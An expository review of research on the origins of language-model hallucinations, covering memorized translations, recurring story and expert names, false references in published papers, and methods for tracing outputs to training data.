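Machine translation had shown similar behaviour years earlier. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used "hallucinations" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". In the same year, users of Google Translate found that it translated nonsense input as prophecies. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori produced a warning about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus. *Google Translate’s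 AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) described similar results from Hawaiian.

Sean Colbath, a machine translation scientist, suggested to Motherboard that Google had trained on the Bible, one of the few long texts available in many small languages, and that the model was reproducing pieces of it. Google declined to say. This fits the Somali examples, which mentioned cubits and the "sons of Gershon", as Exodus and Numbers do. It can't account for the Maori output, which put the Doomsday Clock at three minutes to midnight. The clock dates from 1947 and stood at that time in 2015 and 2016, so a modern religious publication is a more likely source.

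Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced such guesses with experiments. They trained ten small German-to-English models, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs out of 160,000. For each pair they calculated:

memorization value = average match with the pair in training − average match with the pair left out

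A high value means that models translate the sentence as the training data does only if they have seen that pair. The researchers took the 100 pairs with the highest values and 100 random others, and tried adding each of 30 common words to the start of each German sentence. For 51 of the memorized sentences and one of the random ones, at least one added word led to a translation that had almost nothing in common with the translation without it. The gap depends on the measure of a match. When only perfect translations counted, it shrank to 8 against 4, which could be chance.

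This links hallucination to memorized inputs, but the strange outputs could still have been new text. Another experiment by Raunak and colleagues shows that some hallucinations are copied from the training data. They added about 21,000 wrong pairs to the training data, in several patterns. In one, each of 21 English sentences was paired with 1,000 unrelated German sentences. The model then translated 21 German sentences that weren't in its training data, and 8 of the results were exact copies of a training sentence. From English to German, there were 2 copies. When the wrong pairs were all different from one another, 7 of the 21 German sentences led to hallucinations, but none was a copy. A model trained without wrong pairs didn't hallucinate on any of them.

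One model translated a German sentence about strict inspections as "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and added that it is a privilege to fight. This is nearly word for word from a speech in the American sitcom *The Office*, though it sounds like raving. Another model produced "that is what she said", a running joke in the same series, so the researchers probably planted both lines.

The test is small, at twenty-one sentences, but it has a proper control. It also supports the subtitle explanation for Whisper, in which training would have paired the same credit line with thousands of unrelated stretches of audio.

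Models trained on ordinary data occasionally copy in this way. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, trained an English-to-German model on 48.2 million pairs and looked for training translations that it reproduced exactly after reading at most three quarters of the source. They found 520 in 208,242. For example, the training data translates "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" as "Warum in Peru studieren?", which omits "Spanish Courses". The model gave the same incomplete translation when the researchers changed "Spanish" to "University" or "Summer". Changing the beginning of the source usually stopped the model from reproducing the memorized translation. Adding an exclamation mark at the front produced a different, generally better translation for 339 of the 520.

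Adding a word to the beginning of a sentence caused hallucinations in the 2021 experiment but often corrected an error in the later study. The 2021 method selects unusual examples that a model translates well only after training on them, while the later method selects bad translations that the opening words trigger.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Chatbots also have little to go on when someone asks for a story without saying what it should be about. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five versions of this request, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each to each of four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent and the name Elias in 26.5 percent. More than half of Claude's stories were titled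 "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were so common in these stories, which makes the 88.3 percent less surprising. The comparison with human writing is more informative, since "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 published novels. The most common name varied by model, with Gemini using Elias, GPT using Mara and OLMo using Elara, but all four models wrote about lighthouses.

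OLMo is the only one of the four models with public training data. The table gives each word's frequency per million words. The last column is OLMo's rate divided by the rate in the stories from its post-training data.

| Word | OLMo's stories | Post-training stories | Pretraining fiction | Published novels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,625.5 | 108 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 61 |
| Lighthouse | 1,958.7 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 194 |
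| Elias | 893.2 | 52.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 17 |
| Librarian | 304.4 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 26 |
| Mara | 84.8 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 4 |

The words are in the training data, but something in training made the model strongly prefer them. Neither copying nor free invention explains these numbers. The words come from many stories, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contain any of the 11, so a model that matched its training data would write about lighthouses far less often. A writer choosing freely would have no reason to return to the same building thousands of times. On a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, only 0.09 percent of 272,600 human stories mention a lighthouse.

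The later stages of post-training are the most likely cause. In the first stage, where the model learns to imitate example answers, 3.0 percent of the stories contain one of the words. The share rises to 8.0 percent in the next stage, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and to 10.9 percent in the last, which rewards good answers. Small preferences can compound in such training. If each round raised the odds of a name by 10 percent, 50 rounds would multiply them by about 117.

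Hamilton and Mimno conjecture that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content. Both are common in the post-training stories, so a model that avoids them may be left with tales of lighthouse keepers. Hamilton and Mimno leave this conjecture for others to test. It would explain why the stories are harmless, but not why so many are set in a lighthouse rather than a school, for example.

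*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites another proposed cause, that the people who rate answers prefer what is familiar. It also overstates Hamilton and Mimno's findings by crediting them with tracing the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno found stories that contain the words, but they conclude that the words' frequency can't account for the result. Retraining OLMo without those stories would show how much the stories matter.

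Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own experiment is evidence against a single stored text. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters have the same name:

sum of c × (c − 1) over all names, divided by N × (N − 1)

*c* is the number of characters with a given name and *N* is the total number of characters. If 4 of 10 characters are called Elias and the rest have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 12/90, or about 13 percent. In ordinary use the models averaged 7.3 percent. When the researchers banned the most common names, the models overused other names instead. If one memorized story were responsible, banning its hero's name should have removed most of the repetition.

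To fix this, they had the model write the story with placeholders and then suggest five sets of names. Software chose among these, favouring names that had seldom appeared before, and the average fell to 0.4 percent. The models could therefore produce a wide range of names but rarely did so without being asked.

### Experts who do not exist

Models' habit of reusing names makes their fiction dull and, more seriously, can put nonexistent people on record. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models 30 times for a fictional expert. Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in 66 percent of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93 percent. Newer Claude models named Vasquez in 6 to 30 percent. Brzozowski and Chung take the decline as a sign that Anthropic suppressed the name, but a change in training data could also explain it.

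They also report that Claude pairs Vasquez with a colleague, Marcus Chen, far more often than chance would predict, but their figures support a weaker claim. Across nine Claude models, the two names appeared together in about 26 of 270 answers to requests for a pair of experts, compared with about 13 expected if the names were independent. Claude Sonnet 4 had the most joint appearances, with 7 against an expected 5 or so.

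These names have spread beyond chatbots. A Spanish-language website about volcanoes presents Vasquez and Chen as its expert team. On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers attributed to two nonexistent journals. The papers were dated 2020 to 2023, but nearly all entered the registry in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the researchers had searched by journal title rather than by author. Real people have this name too, so the name alone doesn't prove that a record is fake.

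The origin of the names is uncertain. Brzozowski and Chung cite a blogger who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in a public collection of science fiction book descriptions. Another writer suggested that Elara Voss, a name GPT models often produce, combines the names of characters from two video games, Elara Dorne and Lilian Voss. Both ideas are plausible, but neither writer could inspect the models' training data.

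One invented expert did become training data. Brzozowski and colleagues had earlier examined models trained on text that Claude had written about five unrelated subjects, and a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept turning up in the models' output. Claude had used her as its standard fictional expert, and the other models had memorized her name from Claude's text.

### What recurrence shows

When a model keeps giving the same output for unrelated inputs, that output is a default the model uses when the input doesn't determine the answer. The default may come from one text, many texts or the way developers trained the model. A subtitle credit that includes a website's name almost certainly has a written source, while a single name such as Elias doesn't point to any one text.

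Agreement between models doesn't establish the origin either, since they may share training text or methods. A better test is to sample the same model after each stage of training. If lighthouses became unusually common in OLMo's output only after preference training, the training method would be the likelier cause, although the stories used at that stage could also contribute. If they were already unusually common after pretraining, the cause would have to be the web data.

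An entry that appeared only once in Zolkepli's phrase list is harder to explain. It begins "this vehicle s got 72 00 miles on it", which sounds like someone selling a car in a video. Whisper may have reproduced a line from its training data or generated one in the style of such videos. Or the clip may have contained a voice that its labellers missed, in which case the transcript was correct.

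## References and links: from exact recall to invention

A scholarly reference has separate parts: authors, a title, a journal, a year, page numbers and often a link. A model can get the title right and the journal wrong, so checking each part shows how much the model recalled and how much it made up. Citations of court cases have a similar structure, and lawyers have filed invented ones in court.

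Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, proposed false references as a "model organism" for hallucination research, like the fruit fly in biology. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, but a web search for the exact title is a fair substitute because publishers want readers to find their papers. Four computer scientists each checked the search-based labels for 100 titles, and none disagreed with more than one.

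### Famous papers and obscure ones

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) tested whether a model recalls famous papers better than obscure ones. GPT-4.1, without web access, recommended five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Niimi looked up all 100 references on Google Scholar. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, a longer analysis of the same references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched nothing.

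Where a real paper existed, software scored the similarity between the generated reference and the true one, with 1 as a near-perfect match. The number of times other papers had cited it stood in for how often its details appear in the training data. The best-fitting line was:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The line predicts a similarity of about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000.

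*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* also fits an S-shaped curve and derives two thresholds. The model starts to shift from composing references to recalling them near 90 citations, and it reproduces them almost word for word from about 1,200. But the change is gradual. On the fitted curve, a paper with 10 citations is already a quarter of the way from the lowest similarity to the highest, one with 90 is halfway, and one with 1,248 is four fifths of the way. The upper threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect scores, and references to some papers well above it were still wrong. For a paper on retrieval-augmented generation with 12,218 citations, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, venue, volume and pages.

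The model recalls some parts of a reference more easily than others. Among the 68 partly correct references, titles and first authors became more accurate as citations rose, beginning at fairly low counts. Co-authors and journals were nearly always wrong below about 1,000 citations. This makes sense because blogs and lecture notes often mention a paper's title and first author, while the journal and volume seldom appear outside reference lists.

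The accuracy of the year showed no relationship with citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year when research on the topic was busy, but the prompt is a simpler explanation. It specified "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four published examples of errors in highly cited references, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. The analysis of separate parts also leaves out the 15 perfect references, in which the year was right. Repeating the test with a different year in the sample record would show how much the prompt affects the year.

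One of the comparisons exaggerates the effect of citations. Niimi gave each reference 2 points if it was correct, 1 if partly correct and 0 if the paper didn't exist, then split all 100 references into halves by citation count. The highly cited half averaged 1.245 and the other half 0.725. But the 17 nonexistent papers had no citations, so they presumably all fell into the lower half, which would average about 1.09 without them. The correlation among real papers avoids this problem and is strong, at 0.75.

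But the thresholds come from 100 references, one model and one field. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models across 40 fields and found that between 14 and 95 percent of their references were false, so another model could have very different thresholds. GPT-4.1 also chose which papers to recommend, probably ones it recalled well. Citation counts are a rough proxy too, especially since Niimi collected them 16 months after the model's training data ended. A better test would pick papers at random, count how often their details occur in an open training corpus, and have a model trained on that corpus complete the references. The general pattern is still believable, because it matches the results for popular books and the theory that models tend to err on facts they have seen only once.

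### One false reference, part by part

GPT-4.1 cited a paper that doesn't exist when asked for papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. The table compares the parts of that citation with the real papers that Niimi identified as likely sources.

| Part | GPT-4.1's version | Closest real source |
|---|---|---|
| First two authors | Chitturi, P., and Raghunathan, B. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, the first two authors of a 2007 marketing paper |
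| Other authors | Sciandra, R., and Sikora, J. | None identified |
| Start of the title | "RFM and CLV: Using" | The same four words begin a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee |
| Rest of the title | "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | None identified |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
| Year, volume and issue | 2010, volume 12, issue 1 | Consistent with the journal's numbering |
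| Pages | 1–10 | None identified |

The year, volume and issue fit together, although Niimi calls the numbers fictitious. The journal published volume 9, issue 3 in 2008 and volume 14, issue 4 in 2013, so volume 12 would have begun in 2010. The authors' initials are wrong, but their surnames appear in the same order as in the real paper, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The cited paper is fictional, but most parts of the reference probably come from training data. That makes the reference a recombination, although people usually call it a fabrication. Nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4.1's training data, so we can't confirm where the parts came from, and "none identified" doesn't mean that the model invented a part. In another reference, GPT-4.1 gave the author list of a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, but added "A Review and New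 Perspectives" to the title. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* treats those words as generic survey wording, but they are the subtitle of *Representation Learning*, a well-known 2013 survey co-written by Yoshua Bengio, who is also in GPT-4.1's list.

Recombination seems to be common. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines a false psychology reference whose three authors have written together on similar subjects. Its DOI, a permanent identifier for a paper, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits 111 million references. Authors named in false references were only 22.2 percent less likely than those in real ones to match an existing researcher, and those who did match had published 68.8 percent more papers than authors named in comparable real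 references. One would expect this if models assemble references from names that appear often in their training data.

A model's consistency can help separate recalled titles from invented ones. Agrawal and colleagues asked models three times, in separate conversations, who had written a given paper. The models often named the same authors for real papers and different ones for false titles. The test works less well for recombined titles. When asked about "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one model gave two answers that agreed and a third that named Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff, who wrote a real textbook with almost the same title. An exact-match web search would also miss that resemblance.

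### Dead links and invented links

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because it never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish the two. The paper classes a failed link as stale if the archive has a copy and as hallucinated if it doesn't. It applies this test to about 23,000 links from ten systems with web search, including two "deep research" agents that search repeatedly and write long reports. The table shows six of the ten systems.

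| System | Links | Failed | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

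These systems searched the web, so their errors may not come from memory. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of pages it has just read, which would recombine its input rather than its training data. They also take stale links as a sign that a system retrieved pages from an outdated search index. But a model could equally recall an address that was in its training data and has since stopped working. The archive can't distinguish these explanations, though a log of the pages each system opened would.

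The archive is also incomplete, so a page that existed but was never saved counts as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but still describe their figures as a lower bound. The four OpenAI models other than the deep research agent had a total of roughly 109 failed links, and the archive held no copy of any of them. The models may have invented them all, but a complete absence of stale links is suspicious, and a technical cause, such as extra characters added to each address, could produce the same result.

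### Counting false references in published papers

Researchers don't agree on when a reference is false. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, count a reference as fabricated if no publication has the claimed title. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) leaves out references with the wrong title but the right authors, journal, volume and pages. The investigators contacted some of the researchers concerned and found that the cause was technical, such as an error in reference-management software.

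Automatic checks flag many genuine references, so most of the careful counts include a manual check. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references in computing education papers as hallucinated. At SIGCSE, the one conference with complete data for both years, the confirmed number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 false references from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The company GPTZero had found them with software and then checked them by hand. In Naddaf and Quill's analysis, *Nature* journalists checked the 100 publications that another company's software had rated most suspicious. They found false references in 65 and only genuine ones in 22, and could not decide about the other 13.

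| Source | Publications | Share with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 from five large publishers, 2025 | 1.6% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers in PubMed Central, 2025 | 0.2% |

The share of biomedical papers with fabricated references is rising quickly. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), it was one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

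Zhao and colleagues estimated the total number of false references without judging whether each one was false. They searched scholarly databases for each title, used GPT-4o-mini to remove sources that weren't academic, and looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar. Some titles had always failed to match because of typing errors and gaps in the databases. The researchers measured that share for the years before chatbots came into wide use and attributed the later excess to language models. For 2025, they estimated an excess of 146,932 references across three preprint servers and PubMed Central.

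Two of these studies cover PubMed Central, and their results differ by a factor of more than 40. In August 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27 percent of references were hallucinated. With about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 14 false references per 100 papers. The 2025 figures from Topaz and colleagues imply about 0.3 per 100 papers.

Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that they checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23 percent. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so most inventions were presumably in the excluded group, and the lower figure is best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high, because anything else that has made titles harder to match since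 2022 would add to the excess.

These counts don't show where a false reference came from. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that tools that search the web and generate citations may be responsible. If so, some of the growth has little to do with what models memorized.

### False references that acquire real sources

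False references spread through the literature before chatbots existed. The publisher Elsevier made up a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer and others, to show authors how to format a reference. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) describes how other publications came to cite it nearly 400 times. A model that recommends this paper today could be repeating a falsehood it learned from those citations.

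A newer case probably began with a chatbot. In December 2025 the journal editor Ben Williamson found a reference to "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 article he had supposedly published in the *European Educational Research Journal*. He never wrote it, as he explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), but the same journal had published his real article *Digital education governance* (2016). Other papers also cite the nonexistent article. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes an analysis that describes the false reference as a combination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

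The same false reference may appear in many papers because models arrive at the same likely combination each time, or because authors and chatbots with web search copy it from papers that already cite it. Google Scholar makes copying easier because it can list a work that it knows only from other papers' references. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. They also found that journals don't reliably remove false references. When they traced 2,241 preprints to their published versions, 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained.

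A false reference also becomes harder to detect as it spreads. In their main count, Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so the count can miss the false references that have spread most widely. The web search that Agrawal and colleagues used would also find such a title. That result would correctly suggest that the title may be in the training data, but wrongly suggest that the paper exists.

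Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn these references, since developers train on many of the same open papers. That is likely, but their audit doesn't test it. One could test it by choosing a false reference that first appeared after one model's training data ended and before a newer model's did, then asking both models for papers on the subject with web search turned off. If only the newer model kept producing the reference, it had probably learned it from the papers that cite it. If both did, the older model must have composed it independently, and the newer one might have too.

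## Experiments that control what a model is trained on

To find out whether a text caused an output, researchers have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included it, then compare what they write. Comparing existing models with different training dates can suggest where a falsehood came from, but their developers will have changed much else between them.

### The effect of a training text

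Suppose that a chatbot dates a bridge to 1847 and that a tourist website contains the same mistake. The effect of the website on that answer is:

effect = P(answer | trained with the text) − P(answer | trained without it)

Each probability should be an average over several training runs, because training starts from random weights and usually presents the texts in random order. If models answer "1847" with a probability of 0.30 when trained with the website and 0.02 when trained without it, the website caused most of the "1847" answers. If both figures are 0.30, the website had no effect, even though its text matches the answer.

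If twenty websites copied a mistake and together caused a model's error, removing one of them would change almost nothing. Researchers therefore often remove every text that states a given fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with a GPT-2 model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together at least ten times in the data. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for three phrasings. The model had learned 20.5 percent of the facts, or about 660.

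The researchers then deleted every sentence that contained both names of a learned fact, as well as sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. A second model, trained on what remained, failed on 261 of the 660 facts but still knew the rest. It may have guessed some of these correctly from indirect clues. Others may have survived because a text can name a person in one sentence and then say "She was born in Warsaw" in the next, which contains only one of the names. The second model also learned roughly 160 facts that the first had not. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that deleting sentences about Warsaw removed it as a competing answer to Prague for the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the gains and losses.

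Experiments that control a model's training data are practical only for small models or a few selected texts. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web texts. Measuring each text's effect by retraining without it would have taken another 365 million training runs. Even limited checks take a lot of computing time. The retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

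Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the cost by combining ten experiments, which together changed only 1.8 percent of the 210 billion training tokens. This works only if the experiments don't affect one another, and a separate test found negligible interactions. Another way to save money is unlearning, or training a finished model to suppress something it has learned. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) calls this an imperfect substitute for retraining, because the suppressed behaviour can return and unlearning can damage related knowledge.

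### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate a text's effect using only the finished model. They rely on gradients, which training uses anyway. The gradient for a text lists, for every weight, how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the model's error on the text. Training shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. If the same shift also reduces the error on a particular answer, training on the text makes that answer more probable. The influence score compares the two gradients:

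influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(text)

Without the middle term, the formula multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. For a model with two weights, if the answer's gradient is (2, 1) and the text's is (3, −1), the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so the text supports the answer. A text with a gradient of (−1, 2) would score 0 and have no influence on the answer. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the contribution of weight changes that would sharply raise the error on the rest of the training data.

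For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and works with a much smaller matrix. The theory also assumes that training has reached a point of minimum error, but developers rarely train language models that far. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the usual corrections for this problem produce scores that no longer estimate the effect of leaving a text out. Researchers can only find out whether the scores are useful by testing them on cases with a known answer.

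### How well the methods find planted facts

When researchers teach a model facts it could not have known, they know which texts taught it those facts. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark on this principle in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They took facts that a pretrained model got wrong and fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) with sentences stating those facts. Each tracing method then ranked several hundred candidate sentences for each fact. It scored 1 if a true source came first, 1/2 if the first true source came second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

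The best gradient-based method averaged 0.62, while a simple search for matching words reached 0.78 without using the model. The researchers also tested made-up facts about numbered entities, writing the names in several ways to hinder the word search. On these facts, the gradient method scored 1.00 and the word search 0.88. One reason for the difference is saturation. The model may have already learned part of a real fact during pretraining, so the planted sentence adds little and has a small gradient.

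Gradient methods did even worse when they had more texts to choose from. Chang and colleagues tested one called TRAK, which scored 0.401 when each fact came with about 300 wrong candidates but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences in the collection. In *DATE-LM* (2025), which reused 285 of the 2022 benchmark's facts, word search still scored 0.68 for the model Pythia 1B, and the best gradient method scored 0.35.

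A language model can also read the candidates and judge which ones support the fact. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) scored 0.72 this way on a measure that penalizes both missed sources and wrong ones, compared with 0.40 for word search and 0.02 for a gradient method. But neither word search nor *FASTTRACK* examines the model that gave the answer. Both would return the same sentences for a model that had never trained on them, so they can find possible sources but can't show that any of them affected the answer.

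In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found why gradient methods fail and greatly improved them. They taught Qwen3.5-4B fictitious facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. TRAK, a gradient method, found about 90 percent of the true sources when one document taught each fact, but less than 10 percent when 50 differently worded documents did. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced its success to nearly zero. Repetition and similar wording are normal in web text, so these failures would probably also occur with real training data.

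Yu and colleagues then calculated a score for each token. Only a few tokens in a document, such as the value that the function returns, carry the evidence, and the standard method averages them with all the others. The usual measure of error further reduces their contribution, because a token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the token. If the model has learned the value so well that p is 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, so the token that taught the model the fact contributes very little.

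The researchers switched to a measure of error that lacks this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test of the simplest gradient method, the standard version found 1 percent of the true sources. Counting only the top ten tokens raised this to 30 percent, changing only the error measure raised it to 35 percent, and both changes together raised it to 100 percent. Across all the planted-fact tests, the combination improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

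They also removed the highest-ranked texts from the 2022 benchmark's training data and retrained the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8 percent with the standard version of TRAK and by 40 percent with the new error measure. This is strong evidence that the new scores identify texts that matter for the model's accuracy on those facts. However, all the answers in the planted-fact tests were one token long, and the best number of tokens to count varied by task. Someone tracing a real hallucination has no known sources to help choose that number. Fine-tuning sets are also tiny compared with pretraining data, so these results don't show that the method would work on a whole pretraining corpus.

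### Why the most influential text may not state the fact

Many training texts raise the probability of an answer without stating it. If someone asks a model where a French painter was born, thousands of pages about other French people born in Paris make the answer "Paris" more likely, even if none of them mentions the painter.

For each fact they tested, Chang and colleagues retrieved ten texts, trained their finished 8-billion-weight model for one more step on each, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Texts retrieved with TrackStar raised it more than those retrieved with word search, although word search was better at finding texts that state the fact. Many of the TrackStar texts stated the fact, but others only reinforced general expectations about names, common places or the type of relation. As models grew and trained on more text, the most influential texts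 became more likely to state the fact. The test measures the effect of adding a text again, which may differ from the effect of removing it, since the model had already seen each text twice.

Sindlinger and colleagues examined the facts that their model lost when they deleted the supporting sentences. Of the ten texts ranked most influential for each fact, at most 26 percent contained both of the fact's names. In a similar experiment with public-domain and openly licensed text, the figure was at most 35 percent. With K-FAC, one of their ranking methods, 66 percent of the top ten were Wikipedia texts that mentioned only one of the names. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22 percent, including some of those Wikipedia texts. The researchers attribute the fragments to how they scaled the scores, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

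The methods may have found more of the real causes than the 26 percent suggests. The model had demonstrably depended on the deleted sentences, but the researchers counted those that contained only one of the names as misses.

A list of influential texts is even harder to interpret for a hallucination, because the methods always rank some texts highest, even if nothing in the training data states the false answer. If the top texts state the false answer, and a model retrained without them stops giving it, the hallucination is a learned falsehood. If each text supports only part of the answer, the model probably combined general associations. The experiments described here traced facts that the models had learned correctly, so they don't show how well the methods work on hallucinations of unknown origin.

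### Models trained on a known set of facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) controlled the entire training set by training models from scratch only on three-part facts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and a song title. The smallest version of the dataset had about 6.5 million facts, and each appeared once per pass through the data. The researchers gave the models the first two parts of a fact and asked for the third. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the training data didn't contain it for that question. By this definition, the models invented every wrong answer, even though the training data contained the right one.

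The largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, still answered about 5 percent of these questions wrongly after as many as 200 passes through the smallest dataset. When the software always picked the most likely token, the error rate fell to about 1.5 percent. Random sampling therefore caused most of the errors, and the model had stored more of the right answers than it gave under random sampling. But many questions have several right answers, such as who wrote a paper, and the model names fewer of them when the software always picks the most likely token.

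Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts that the researchers had kept out of the training data. When the training data contained ten times as many facts, a model of the same size, trained for the same length, made more errors on that data because it had more to memorize. The models needed at least 20 passes through the training data to come close to their lowest error rates, but developers usually train on most text only once or a few times. Training for longer also tended to make the models worse at questions about facts they had not seen.

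We can't apply these error rates to chatbots. Ordinary text repeats well-known facts in many wordings, which probably makes them easier to learn, while an obscure fact may appear only once. The experiment does show that models can hallucinate even when the correct information is in their training data and no falsehood is, since these models trained on the correct answer many times and still sometimes made up a false one.

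### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on new, correct facts can make it less accurate about others. Gekhman and colleagues linked fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts to hallucination in 2024. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a controlled test that fine-tuned a model on both facts it knew and facts it did not. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and correctly answered up to 93 percent of a separate set of questions. As it began to learn the unfamiliar facts, its accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percentage points.

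Fine-tuning on any facts could have caused this decline, so the researchers repeated the experiment without the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on the separate questions remained stable. The only planned difference was in the training data, so learning the unfamiliar facts caused the decline.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, its response imitates the answers to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. The paper also reports that newly learned names become more probable in contexts where they don't belong. Some of these hallucinations could therefore be misplaced recall, in which the model stores a new name correctly and then produces it in answer to the wrong question.

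The same paper reports that adding a small number of familiar facts late in fine-tuning reduces the problem. A few examples could hardly teach the model everything it seemed to have forgotten, so the older facts were probably still in its weights, and the new training had made them harder to retrieve.

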